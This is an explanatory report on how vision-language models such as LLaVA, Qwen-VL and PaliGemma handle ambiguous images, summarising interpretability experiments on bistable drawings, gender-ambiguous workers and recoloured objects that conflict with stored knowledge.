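# Changing attention and internal representations to stabilise vision-language models on ambiguous inputs

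## How a vision-language model reads an image, and what makes an input ambiguous

A vision-language model is a language model that takes an image along with text and produces text. People use them to describe photographs, answer questions about charts and documents, and read signs and labels. Most tests of these models pair a clear picture with a question that has one right answer. In ordinary use, a picture can be open to two readings, a question can fit several things in the picture, and the picture can contradict what the model learned in training. The model usually answers anyway, and its answer may depend on the wording of the question or on an unstated default. Remedies include writing a better prompt and changing the computation between the image and the answer.

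### From pixels to the next word

*AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026), a dataset of ambiguous questions about photographs, includes a photograph of a living room with several sofas, tables and desks, paired with the question "What shape is this furniture?", as an example where the model should ask which piece the user means. LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model (one whose learned parameters anyone can download), is a convenient example of how a model processes such a pair. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from a vision encoder, a projector and a language model.

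The encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. It divides the 336 × 336 pixel photograph into a 24 × 24 grid of patches and produces one feature vector per patch, 576 in total (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). The projector then maps each feature vector into the space that the language model uses for words. In the original LLaVA, the projector was a single learned matrix W, applied as H = W·Z, where Z holds the image features and H the resulting vectors (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). Liu and colleagues later replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network. The projector's 576 output vectors are the image tokens.

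The patch vectors enter the language model in one sequence with the words of the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same step for another open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL, which places patch vectors in its context like the embeddings of any other tokens. So the language model has no separate channel for images.

The sequence then passes through 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). Each position has a hidden state, a long vector that every layer takes as input and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Only attention moves information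 between positions, so information from the sofa patches must pass through attention at some layer to affect the answer.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, define the operation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values. Each position has one of each, computed from its hidden state with learned matrices. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key measures how well the two match. Dividing it by √d, where d is the number of entries in each of these vectors, keeps the scores from becoming extreme when d is large. The result is the attention logit. The softmax turns a position's logits into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. The position then receives the sum of all values, each multiplied by its attention weight.

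Increasing attention to one part of an input decreases it elsewhere. Suppose a position draws on only two patches, with logits of 2 and 1. Their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Adding 1 to the smaller logit makes both weights 0.5, so the first patch loses almost a third of its weight even though its logit is unchanged.

An attention head is one such operation with its own matrices, and a layer runs many heads in parallel. According to *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B, a more recent open-weight model, has 36 layers of 32 heads each (1,152 in total) and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer act independently and that their outputs are added together. They also distinguish a head's attention weights, which determine the positions it draws from, from its value and output matrices, which determine what it copies. Changing a head's attention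 weights therefore leaves its copying rule unchanged.

In LLaVA-1.5's language model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Prompts normally put the image before the question, so the hidden states of the image tokens are the same whatever the user asks. If the model selects one sofa in response to an ambiguous question, it does so at the question and answer positions.

After the last layer, a linear map and another softmax turn the hidden state of the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. The output has no separate signal for ambiguity, so ambiguity can appear only as probability spread over competing words, which may have other causes, or as generated text that mentions the ambiguity.

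Some newer models add image features inside the language model as well as at its input. In Qwen3-VL, a merger compresses each 2 × 2 block of features into one image token, and the model also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares three independent versions of this scheme, which differ in whether the later additions bring finer image detail or only features from other depths of the encoder. Erasing the image tokens at the input of such a model does not remove all the image information, because the model adds more in later layers.

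### Where one can intervene

Each step of this computation is a place where someone could try to steady the answer.

| Place | What changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The wording of the question, added instructions or examples | A text box |
| Attention logits | Scores for chosen heads and positions, before the softmax | The weights, and code that alters the attention step itself |
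| Head outputs | The vector one head adds, which can be scaled, zeroed or replaced | The weights, and code that separates the heads |
| Layers | How much a whole layer adds, or which layers shape the next-token probabilities | The weights, and code that runs between layers |
| Hidden states | The running vector at chosen positions, for example by adding a steering vector | The weights, and code that runs between layers |
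| Weights | The learned matrices, by further training | The weights, training data and the hardware to train |

In *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) edited the hidden states of seven models by setting the vectors at the image positions to zero at a chosen layer, then measured how far accuracy fell. Accuracy fell sharply when they did this at early layers. Beyond about layer 18 to 20 the edit had little effect, except near the final layers of LLaVA-1.5 and a few other models, where accuracy dropped again. They used standard question-answering benchmarks, so the results indicate which layers matter for using the image on ordinary questions, but not whether the same pattern holds for ambiguous ones.

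That experiment requires access to a model's internals, which a chat interface doesn't provide. Jang and Kim could question GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the two models they trained further were small open-weight ones. Published tests of internal changes use open-weight models for the same reason, and it is unknown whether their results carry over to closed systems.

### Four kinds of ambiguous input

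The duck-rabbit drawing is a bistable image because the same lines can be seen as a duck's bill or a rabbit's ears. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) collected 29 such images. The question "What animal is this?" is clear, but the duck-rabbit drawing supports two answers, so a good reply names both.

In the living room example, every sofa is clearly visible, but the question could refer to any of them. This is referential ambiguity, and several datasets now cover it. *RAcQUEt* (2024) consists of questions whose referent cannot be determined from the image. *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions* (2025) has 5,500 examples, about half of them ambiguous, and marks every image region the words could refer to. A vague word doesn't always make a question ambiguous. "What toppings are on this?" is clear when the image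 shows only one hot dog, and asking for clarification would annoy the user.

Sources of evidence can also disagree. Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a blue banana and asked "What colour is this banana?" The pixels are blue, but nearly all the model's training data presents bananas as yellow. A false caption in the prompt would create the same conflict. Answering from what the image shows is visual grounding, and answering from stored knowledge is prior grounding. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) documents a milder case on a clear photograph. A captioning model described "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. A classifier given only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, whereas a language model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" first. The image should decide whether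 there is a fork. It should usually decide the banana's colour too, although the photographer may have lit a yellow banana with a blue lamp.

Finally, the image may not contain enough information to answer the question. For example, a photograph of a closed cardboard box does not contain the answer to "What is in the box?" Redistributing attention cannot help here, because no region of the image holds the missing evidence. The honest reply is "I can't tell," but Jang and Kim cite earlier work in which models tended to answer unanswerable questions anyway.

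Other classifications exist, such as the one in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which includes referential ambiguity, misspelled questions and questions with an unclear purpose.

### What "stable" can mean

Writers on this subject use "stable" for at least three properties, which this report names separately. *Consistency* means the answer stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as a synonym in the question or a slight tint in the picture. *Correctness* means the answer is right. *Acknowledgement* means the model points out an ambiguity when there is one, and only then. From here on, stable behaviour requires both consistency and acknowledgement. Correctness is a separate matter because a bistable image has no single right answer.

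An intervention can make a model's answers more consistent while stopping it from acknowledging that an image is ambiguous. Suppose we show a model the duck-rabbit drawing and ask the same question in ten different wordings. It answers "duck" five times, "rabbit" three times, and twice says that the drawing can be either. If we then raise the attention on the left side of the drawing, the model answers "duck" all ten times. The answers are more consistent by any measure, but the model no longer says that the drawing can be either, which was the correct description. A user who sees one confident "duck" can't tell that there is another reading.

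The example is invented, but the pattern is plausible. Panagopoulou and colleagues found that most of the models they tested tended to give one reading of a bistable image and kept giving it when the brightness or tint changed. On referential ambiguity, Jang and Kim report that Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before any extra training, responded appropriately to 97.11% of clear questions but only 0.78% of those that called for clarification. It answered nearly all questions directly, whether or not they were clear.

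The definition includes "only then" to rule out the opposite fault, hedging about everything. Jian and colleagues test for both faults by mixing ambiguous and clear questions. Precision is the share of the model's requests for clarification that concerned an ambiguous input, and recall is the share of ambiguous inputs for which the model requested clarification. A model that always asks for clarification has perfect recall but poor precision.

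Both consistency and acknowledgement rest on judgements that people can dispute. Rotating the duck-rabbit by 90 degrees can make the bill point up, as ears do, so a model that changes its answer may be responding to evidence. People also don't fully agree on when a model should ask for clarification. When Jang and Kim had annotators choose a response for 50 questions that the dataset marks as needing clarification, the annotators agreed with the dataset on 32. The highest achievable score for acknowledgement is therefore somewhere below 100%.

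The format of the answer matters too. Liu and colleagues show that an early version of LLaVA-1.5 answers a plain question with "The man is wearing a yellow shirt", but answers "Yellow" when the prompt asks for a single word or phrase. The shorter answer loses nothing here, but the same instruction after a question about the duck-rabbit would leave hardly any room to mention the second animal.

### POPE and CHAIR

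Most experiments on internal changes measure hallucination (statements about an image that the image does not support) rather than stability on ambiguous inputs. They mostly use two benchmarks.

POPE is a set of yes/no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, designed it with equal numbers of present and absent objects. They choose the absent objects at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or, in the "adversarial" setting, from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the image. A common version has 27,000 questions, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025), with 500 images from each of three collections and six questions per image in each of the three settings.

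CHAIR scores captions. Rohrbach and colleagues check the objects a caption mentions against a list of what is in the picture, compiled from human captions and object labels and limited to 80 everyday categories. The measure has two forms:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

POPE and CHAIR are both still in use. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) relies on POPE, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) relies on CHAIR.

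Neither measures ambiguity. POPE has a fixed answer for each question and accepts only "yes" or "no", so a model gets no credit for saying that an object might be either of two things. A model can also be consistent and still score badly. Li and colleagues found that the original LLaVA answered "yes" to about 95% of the questions in the random setting and got 54% right, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

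CHAIR is also sensitive to the wording of the instruction. When Li and colleagues changed it from "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image", LLaVA's CHAIRs score rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, no doubt partly because the captions grew longer. CHAIR can also penalise the better reply to an ambiguous picture. If the object list for a drawing contains a cat but not a dog, the metric counts the dog in "a cat, or possibly a dog" as a hallucination, while "a cat" gets a perfect score.

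## What the model computes when one image supports two readings

If a model answers "duck" to a duck-rabbit drawing, its preference must come from how it processes the lines or from the accompanying words. Panagopoulou and colleagues tested twelve models and found that most keep to one reading, but they examined only the models' inputs and outputs. They gave each model two labels for an image and took the label with the higher probability as its preference.

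Two of their observations suggest that much of this preference comes from the language model. Versions of BLIP-2 that shared image training data but used different language models sometimes had nearly opposite preferences. When a full-strength tint turned the picture into a flat block of colour, most models still showed similar preferences.

Panagopoulou and colleagues conclude that wording affects which reading a model chooses more than brightness or tint does. This holds more for individual models than for the average across all twelve, which changed little between seven different prompts. The large changes came mainly from CLIP and BLIP models, while LLaVA changed less. Some of the effect has little to do with vision. When the researchers changed one image's label from "beggar" to "panhandler", models shifted towards the other reading, a face, probably because "panhandler" is a rarer word.

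### One animal at a time

Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, also looked inside the models. They used a well-known version of the duck-rabbit and added 50 new ones because models may have memorised famous drawings. They made the new drawings with Visual Anagrams, a technique in which an image generator draws a picture that looks like a duck in one orientation and a rabbit after a quarter turn. They kept a picture only if a separate model, GPT-5-nano, named the intended animal at least four times out of five in each orientation. Each drawing had a control in the same style, with a duck and a rabbit side by side.

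The experiment used five LLaVA-family models with the same type of vision encoder. The prompt was "List every animal in the image, each in one word", and the answer always began "I see a". The next-token probabilities then showed how strongly each model favoured each animal.

Small changes to the picture changed the models' answers. All five models favoured the duck when the well-known drawing was upright, but favoured the rabbit after a slight rotation. Depending on the model, the preference reversed at a measurable angle for 40 to 44 of the 50 new drawings. It did not reverse for the two-animal controls. A red circle near the beak pushed the models towards the duck, and one near the rabbit's mouth pushed them towards the rabbit, which roughly matches where people look when they see each animal. The circle's effect was less regular in four models outside the LLaVA family, so it may depend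 partly on the encoder.

Verbal cues could also shift the answer between readings that the image supported, but they could hardly produce a reading that it didn't support. Adding "It starts with 'r'" to the question raised the probability of "rabbit", and "It's Easter" had a weaker effect in the same direction. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, first-letter cues raised the probability of the cued animal to between 0.23 and 0.43 on the ambiguous drawings, but left it at 0.03 to 0.05 on pictures that showed only the other animal. When the picture showed only a rabbit, the cue "It starts with 'd'" mostly produced other animals beginning with d, such as deer and dog.

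The models rarely named both animals. To measure this, Takatsuki and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations rather than one, and added up the probability of those that named one animal and of those that named several. They tested each new drawing near its reversal angle, where the two readings are about equally strong. They separately asked how many objects were in the image. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B were as follows.

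| Image | Probability of answering "1" object | Probability of answering "2" objects | Share of beam probability naming several animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known duck-rabbit | 0.88 | 0.10 | 7% |
| New ambiguous drawings | 0.88 | 0.09 | 12% |
| Duck and rabbit side by side | 0.01 | 0.87 | 98% |
| Raven-Bear | 0.18 | 0.66 | 51% |

The other four models gave answers naming several animals 3% or less on the new drawings and at least 99% on the controls. The opening "I see a" can't explain the difference, even though it favours a single animal, because the controls had the same opening.

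Raven-Bear is a figure-ground image, in which one animal's outline forms the background of the other. Three of the five models gave 43–51% of the beam probability to answers naming both animals. The other two named only one animal, and they were also the models that most firmly counted one object. This suggests that a model names one animal because it treats the drawing as one object.

If so, getting a model to list two animals would not make it acknowledge the ambiguity. When Takatsuki and colleagues added "There are two animals" to the prompt, the share of cases in which the two LLaVA-1.5 models named several animals rose to between 37% and 56%. But a duck-rabbit doesn't contain two animals, so listing two is a different mistake.

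### How the readings compete inside the language model

Takatsuki and colleagues looked for the two readings inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, starting with the image tokens. They used the logit lens, which takes hidden states from earlier layers and turns them into word probabilities using the model's last step. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) had shown on clear photographs that late-layer image tokens often decode into words for the objects they cover, and that ablating an object's tokens makes the model much worse at identifying it.

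In the duck-rabbit drawing, some image tokens decoded into "bird" and others into "rabbit", each in the part of the drawing that supports that reading. Setting the tokens for one animal to zero reduced that animal's probability in the answer to almost nothing. The language model therefore holds evidence for both animals at once, in different positions.

Direct logit attribution estimates how much each component of the model adds to a word's score. The scores for "bird" and "rabbit" both rose sharply from about layer 20 of 32. Attention contributed strongly in layers 20 to 26, and most of its contribution came from the image tokens. The attention heads that did most to separate the two scores attended to small regions of the image associated with one animal or the other.

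Rotation and the red circle seem to act on the image tokens, before this reading step. As the drawing turned or the circle moved, the number of bird tokens minus rabbit tokens broadly followed the difference between the two final scores. This is a correlation, but it fits the ablation result.

Information from verbal cues took a different path through the model. Takatsuki and colleagues ran the model once with "It starts with 'd'" and once with the uninformative "It starts with 'x'". They then copied internal values from the second run into the first (activation patching) to see where the cue's effect disappeared. The information moved mainly in layers 15 to 20, from the cue's position in the text to the final position, where the model chooses its next word.

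They had expected the cue to change where text positions attend in the image. A cue for "duck" might change the queries at those positions so that they better match the keys of the beak region. To test this, they replaced only the queries that text positions used when attending to image tokens. If the cue worked by redirecting attention, this should have removed most of its effect, but it removed only about 3%. Results were similar in the three LLaVA models where they could run the test, and the same replacement had a negligible effect when a rotation or a red circle had changed the answer.

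A cue barely changes what the model looks for in the image, yet it can't make the model report an animal that isn't there. This could happen if the cue simply adds a fixed amount to one animal's score. Suppose the image gives the duck and the rabbit equal scores, and a cue adds 1.5 to the rabbit's. After the softmax, the rabbit's probability rises from 50% to 82%. If the image instead puts the rabbit 5 points behind, the same cue raises its probability from 0.7% to only 3%. These numbers are invented, and Takatsuki and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the example shows that a cue's effect can depend on the image even if the cue doesn't redirect the model's attention.

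The last experiment examined why the models tend to name only one animal. The researchers patched single image tokens from a run on the two-animal control into a run on the ambiguous drawing. A few of these tokens, mostly not the ones that decoded into "bird" or "rabbit", made the model more likely both to count two objects and to continue its answer with "and" instead of a full stop. The link between object count and naming one animal is therefore at least partly causal. In one of the five models, Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B, some tokens affected the "and" without affecting the count, so counting can't be the whole explanation.

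### Both readings in the vision encoder

These experiments start where the image enters the language model. Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, examined the preceding step, the image encoder, using LLaVA-1.6-7B and 83 bistable images. He trained a sparse autoencoder on the encoder layer that feeds the language model. This network breaks a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. He then used clear pictures of each reading to pick 15 features for it, such as 15 for ducks and 15 for rabbits.

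Agate found both sets of features active in 50 of the 69 images he could test. This is only moderately impressive because his threshold was low. He counted the rabbit features as active if they exceeded their median level on clear pictures of ducks, so up to half of those duck pictures would pass as well. The result is much stronger for the duck-rabbits, where all 12 passed, and for the Necker cubes (line drawings of a cube that can be seen from above or below), where 13 of 14 passed. Only 7 of the 16 face-vase images passed, which is no better than clear pictures might do.

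Agate then added the features of the less favoured reading to the encoder's hidden states. At the highest strength, 4 of 12 duck-rabbit captions mentioned a rabbit, compared with 2 of 12 at the lowest strengths. For the drawing that can be seen as a young or an old woman, no caption specified either age at any strength, although the captions began to describe her hair and hat differently. This is weak evidence about how well steering the encoder works, because the test used few images and one model, and had no random features for comparison. The results are consistent with Takatsuki and colleagues' view that both readings can reach the language model and that the choice between them comes later.

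The prompt can also determine whether the model chooses a reading at all. For ten of the images, LLaVA answered "What is in this image?" with a neutral description, such as a line drawing of a person, at least 95% of the time. When Agate asked "Is this an X or a Y?", LLaVA chose a reading for all ten. It favoured one reading by at least 70 to 30 on seven of them and split about evenly on the other three, which were all Necker cubes.

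### What this implies for redirecting attention

None of these experiments tried to stabilise answers with attention edits, which change where a model attends while it runs. What the results imply for such edits is therefore an inference.

If wording affects the answer mainly through the text positions, then making the model attend to the same parts of the image under every wording should remove little of the wording's influence. The 3% result suggests this is true for the duck-rabbit image. An attention edit could still outweigh the wording's effect. The heads in layers 20 to 26 pass on evidence from the image, so forcing them to attend to the beak would probably produce more "duck" answers without prompting the model to mention the rabbit. The tokens that affected whether the model listed a second animal were mostly not the ones that carried the two readings.

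There is some evidence that editing attention heads can help on ambiguous images. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built *AmbiBench*, a benchmark that includes bistable and camouflaged pictures. According to Agate, they raised the accuracy of a small model, InternVL3-2B, from 29% to 42% by amplifying what they call perceptual-switch heads. This substantial gain counts against any claim that attention heads don't matter here. But the gain is in accuracy against reference answers, while the discouraging query result concerns whether the model answers consistently under different wordings.

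Editing a single attention head is less promising. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) ablated heads one at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using randomly selected images rather than ones chosen for ambiguity. Most ablations made no significant difference, apparently because many heads carry information from image to text. An edit would probably have to change a group of heads together.

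### When the image does not show a person's gender

Everyday pictures are often ambiguous because a fact is missing, and a model's default reading can then be unfair as well as arbitrary. For *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated images of people at work whose faces were hidden or turned away, with 60 images for each of 15 occupations. A human annotator discarded any image with visible signs of gender. The researchers then tested four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

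Three of the models almost always used gender-neutral words when asked to describe what the person was doing. LLaVA-1.6 sometimes assigned a gender, usually male, and did so for 80% of delivery drivers. The researchers then asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" and required a one-word answer.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Male" answers, range across the four models |
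|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% |
| Chef | 26% | 100% |
| Waiter | 70% | 98–100% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72–97% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% |

The models called nearly all hairdressers male, although 92% of American hairdressers are women, so they were not simply following the statistics of each occupation. They did not call workers mostly female in any mostly male occupation.

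To compare these answers with what happens inside the models, Marin-Llobet and colleagues devised the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS), which measures whether an image token's hidden state lies closer to words associated with women or with men. They first use a method from *LatentLens* (2026) to project the hidden state into a space where they can compare it with text. That method finds text with similar internal representations, whereas the logit lens predicts a next word. For an image token showing a couch, LatentLens gives "couch", but the logit lens may give "potato".

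LALS then finds the k words nearest to the token in two lists of equal length, one with words such as "woman" and "mother" and the other with words such as "man" and "father". The score for token t at layer ℓ is

LALS(t, ℓ) = (1/k) Σ gᵢ

where gᵢ is +1 for a female word and −1 for a male word, and the sum runs over the k nearest words. With k = 20, a token with 14 female and 6 male neighbours scores (14 − 6)/20 = +0.4. The score for a whole image is the average over the 5% of tokens with the strongest scores in either direction.

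The measure passed several checks. Images without people scored close to zero, and shuffling the male and female labels removed 98% of the signal. Its correlation with a classifier that the researchers trained separately on people whose gender was visible was only moderate (0.52). They expected this because the classifier had learned from cues that the ambiguous images lack.

For firefighters and construction workers, the internal score leaned male throughout the network, and so did the answers. For makeup artists, both leaned female. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the score leaned female in the middle layers but fell sharply towards the last layer, and the pooled answers of the four models were mostly male. The fall was milder in LLaVA. It also appeared in a version of Qwen2-VL without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, so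 that training probably didn't cause it.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the late layers as a filter that suppresses the female signal. The middle-layer score is easier to interpret than the filter, but it still needs some care. A flower shop may lie close to female words because of its flowers, even if the model doesn't represent the florist as a woman. Clothing also affects the signal. Changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the female signal, and a pink hat cut a construction worker's male signal by about half.

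Changing the middle-layer signal for the ambiguous images changes how often the model answers "female". In Qwen2-VL, the researchers removed a single direction, running from male to female words, from the image tokens at layer 16. "Female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, with 20 images per occupation. Adding a female direction in the middle layers raised "female" answers from about 22% to 100%, averaged over three occupations that the model usually called male. A random vector of the same size had little effect.

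Adding the same vector in the late layers had no effect. The answer may no longer depend much on the image tokens by then. If so, the late fall in the female score may accompany the male answers without causing them. But hidden states are several times larger in the late layers, so the added vector was weaker relative to them, which could also explain the result. Marin-Llobet and colleagues do not identify which components produce the fall.

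All four models answered "male" for every firefighter and chef image, though none of the images showed the person's gender. A test that rewarded only consistency would give them a perfect score. The steered model answered "female" just as consistently, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues don't present this as a correction, because it only replaces one default with another. A neutral description is a better answer for these images, and three of the models already gave one when the question allowed it.

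## How the model chooses when the image and its stored knowledge disagree

A photograph of a blue strawberry, like the blue banana, conflicts with the model's stored knowledge, and the wording of the question should determine which the model uses. It should answer "blue" to "What colour is this strawberry here?" and "red" to "What colour is a strawberry usually?" Unlike a question about the duck-rabbit, each of these has one right answer, so a model that gives the same answer to both has made a mistake.

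### Blue strawberries and orange elephants

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues built Visual-Counterfact, the dataset that most of the experiments below use, in *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025). They listed objects with a typical colour, found a photograph of each on a white background, and shifted the object's hue while keeping its texture and shading. To pick the new colour, they asked a vision-language model which colours the object was likely to have and took one of the least likely. The dataset has 575 recoloured images and another 877 that reverse the usual sizes of two objects, so that a fly is bigger than a strawberry, for example. Later papers use between 467 and 493 of the recoloured images.

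Golovanevsky and colleagues asked three 7-billion-parameter models "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" With recoloured photographs, the models answered the first question correctly 82–84% of the time, and most of their errors named a similar colour, such as gold instead of orange. On the second question, they scored 84–87% with a normal photograph but only 38–47% with a recoloured one. They often gave the colour in the photograph even though the question was about strawberries in general.

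*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in five models from three families (Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma 2). Accuracy was 86–96% when the question was about the photograph or the photograph showed the object's normal colour. It fell to between 17.7% and 55.7% when the question asked for the usual colour and the photograph showed a recoloured object. In these errors the picture overrode stored knowledge, the reverse of the broccoli caption, where word habits overrode the picture and the model invented a fork.

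### Swapping values between two runs

To find out which parts of a model make this choice, Lietzow and colleagues used activation patching. They ran each model twice on the same recoloured photograph, once with the "here" question and once with the "usually" question, and saved the internal values at the last position, where the model produces its answer. They then repeated one run (the target), replacing the value at one component with the value from the other run (the source). Because the photograph is the same in both runs, any difference between the saved values must come from the question.

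They patched in both directions. Copying a value from the "here" run into the "usually" run tests whether the component carries something that favours the photograph, and copying in reverse tests for something that favours stored knowledge.

They measured the effect with the difference between two logits, the scores that the model gives to candidate words before the final softmax:

Δ = logit(usual colour) − logit(colour in the photograph)

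The restoration score is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

R = (Δpatched − Δtarget) / (Δsource − Δtarget)

Suppose Δ, the lead of "red" over "blue", is +2 in the "usually" run and −4 in the "here" run. We copy one head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run, and Δ falls to −1. Then R = (−1 − 2) / (−4 − 2) = 0.5, so patching this one head closes half the gap between the runs. A score of 0 means the patch didn't change Δ, and a negative score means it moved Δ away from its value in the "here" run.

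The flip rate is a simpler measure. It is the share of examples in which the patch changes the model's most probable answer:

F = (examples whose top answer changes) / (all examples)

In the invented case, the answer flips because "blue" now ranks above "red". A patch can have a sizeable restoration score and still leave the answer unchanged if the original answer had a large lead.

Lietzow and colleagues first patched the whole hidden state at the last position, one layer at a time. Most of the effect built up over 7 to 16 consecutive layers, starting between 52% and 76% of the way through the network. Copying from "here" into "usually" flipped half the answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than copying in the opposite direction. In LLaVA-NeXT, which has 32 layers, this happened at layer 12 for "here" into "usually" and layer 31 for the reverse. They conclude that the photograph's colour is available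 early at the answer position and that the usual colour needs further computation.

### Removing the heads that carry the choice

Lietzow and colleagues then patched each attention head separately. Most heads had almost no effect in either direction, but 2.5–4.8% lay more than two standard deviations from the average on the main axis of variation. Some of these are "suppressing" heads, which push against the patched direction. The "promoting" heads, whose patches move the answer towards the source run, make up only 1.6–3.8% of all heads.

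Patching shows that a component can change the model's answer. To test whether the answer depends on the promoting heads, the researchers ablated them all together by setting their outputs at the last position to zero.

| Model | Correct "usually" answers, recoloured images | Promoting heads | Images in the ablation test | "Usually" answers flipped | "Here" answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
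| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 17.7% | 9 of 576 | 73 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 55.7% | 21 of 784 | 212 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 21.7% | 24 of 1,024 | 80 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 32.4% | 8 of 208 | 121 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 44.6% | 12 of 672 | 177 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Without these heads, most models that had correctly answered "red" to the "usually" question switched to "blue", while answers to the "here" question hardly changed. Lietzow and colleagues describe this as the models relying on vision by default, with stored knowledge overriding it.

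The effect is large, but it was measured only on images for which the model had answered both questions correctly, 73 to 212 out of 467. Lietzow and colleagues also do not report ablating random heads. Removing the suppressing heads is a partial substitute for that control, since it flipped at most 19.2% of "usually" answers, but every model has fewer suppressing heads than promoting heads.

Models differ in how much the effect depends on a single head. In the smaller PaliGemma, removing one head flipped 58.7% of the "usually" answers. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, removing any single head flipped at most 9.4%, and the group's effect came from many small contributions. Editing a single head could therefore work in one model and fail in another.

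The heads don't seem to be specific to colour. The researchers repeated the whole procedure on 42 pictures from WHOOPS!, a collection of images that defy common sense, such as a snowplough clearing sand. They found most of the same promoting heads, including all 12 in the larger PaliGemma. Ablation flipped 38–59% of knowledge-based answers and 4–14% of visual ones. These percentages are rough because each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant in LLaVA-NeXT.

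### Routing heads and writing heads

Lietzow and colleagues found that the selected heads have two roles. To distinguish these roles, they applied the logit lens to the difference between each head's outputs in the "here" and "usually" runs. For a few late-layer heads, the photograph's colour was among the 20 highest-scoring words in more than 80% of examples. These writing heads add the answer itself to the hidden state. Most of the other selected heads almost never produced the colour word, although removing the group changed the answer. The researchers call them routing heads because they affect which information reaches the later layers.

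In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads placed 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention on the image under the "here" question than under the "usually" question. The share hardly changed in PaliGemma, where the heads attended to the image under both questions but copied different information from it. Attention weights alone therefore don't reveal the mechanism in PaliGemma.

The shift in the other two families does not necessarily contradict the duck-rabbit experiments, in which verbal cues worked almost without redirecting attention. A model given a hint such as "It starts with 'r'" must still answer about the picture, whereas a question with "usually" requires it to disregard the picture. The duck-rabbit test was also causal, while the 19 to 24 points are only a measured difference, so the shift could accompany the change of answer without causing it.

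### Is the image really the default?

Another possible explanation for the ablation result is that some of the routing heads carry the word "usually" to the answer position. Without them, the model would in effect receive the question "What colour is a strawberry?" with a picture of a blue one, and "blue" is a natural reply. The ablation would then show that the heads are needed to follow the instruction, but not that they bring in stored knowledge. Lietzow and colleagues accept that their contrast may partly reflect how the models handle the two prompts, and propose an experiment that varies the image and the question independently.

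The researchers also ran a version that kept the question fixed and varied only the image. It selected a partly different set of heads, and removing these flipped between 1.8% and 40.6% of the visual answers, which the researchers stress is well below 68–96%. But in both Qwen models and LLaVA-NeXT, removing this set flipped a larger share of visual answers than of knowledge-based ones (40.6% against 1.4% in Qwen2.5-VL 3B). So visual answers also depend on particular heads, at least in some models, and the size of the asymmetry depends on how the heads are selected.

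Golovanevsky and colleagues found a similar asymmetry by another method. Adding a vector to the hidden states turned 90–94% of knowledge-based colour answers into visual ones, but only 46–57% of visual answers into knowledge-based ones.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite failure, in which a model is shown a blue banana and answers "yellow". Its results mostly agree with those of Lietzow and colleagues, although its title suggests a conflict. Across ten models, the colour in the photograph finished with a higher score than the object's usual colour in 58% to 96% of 493 images.

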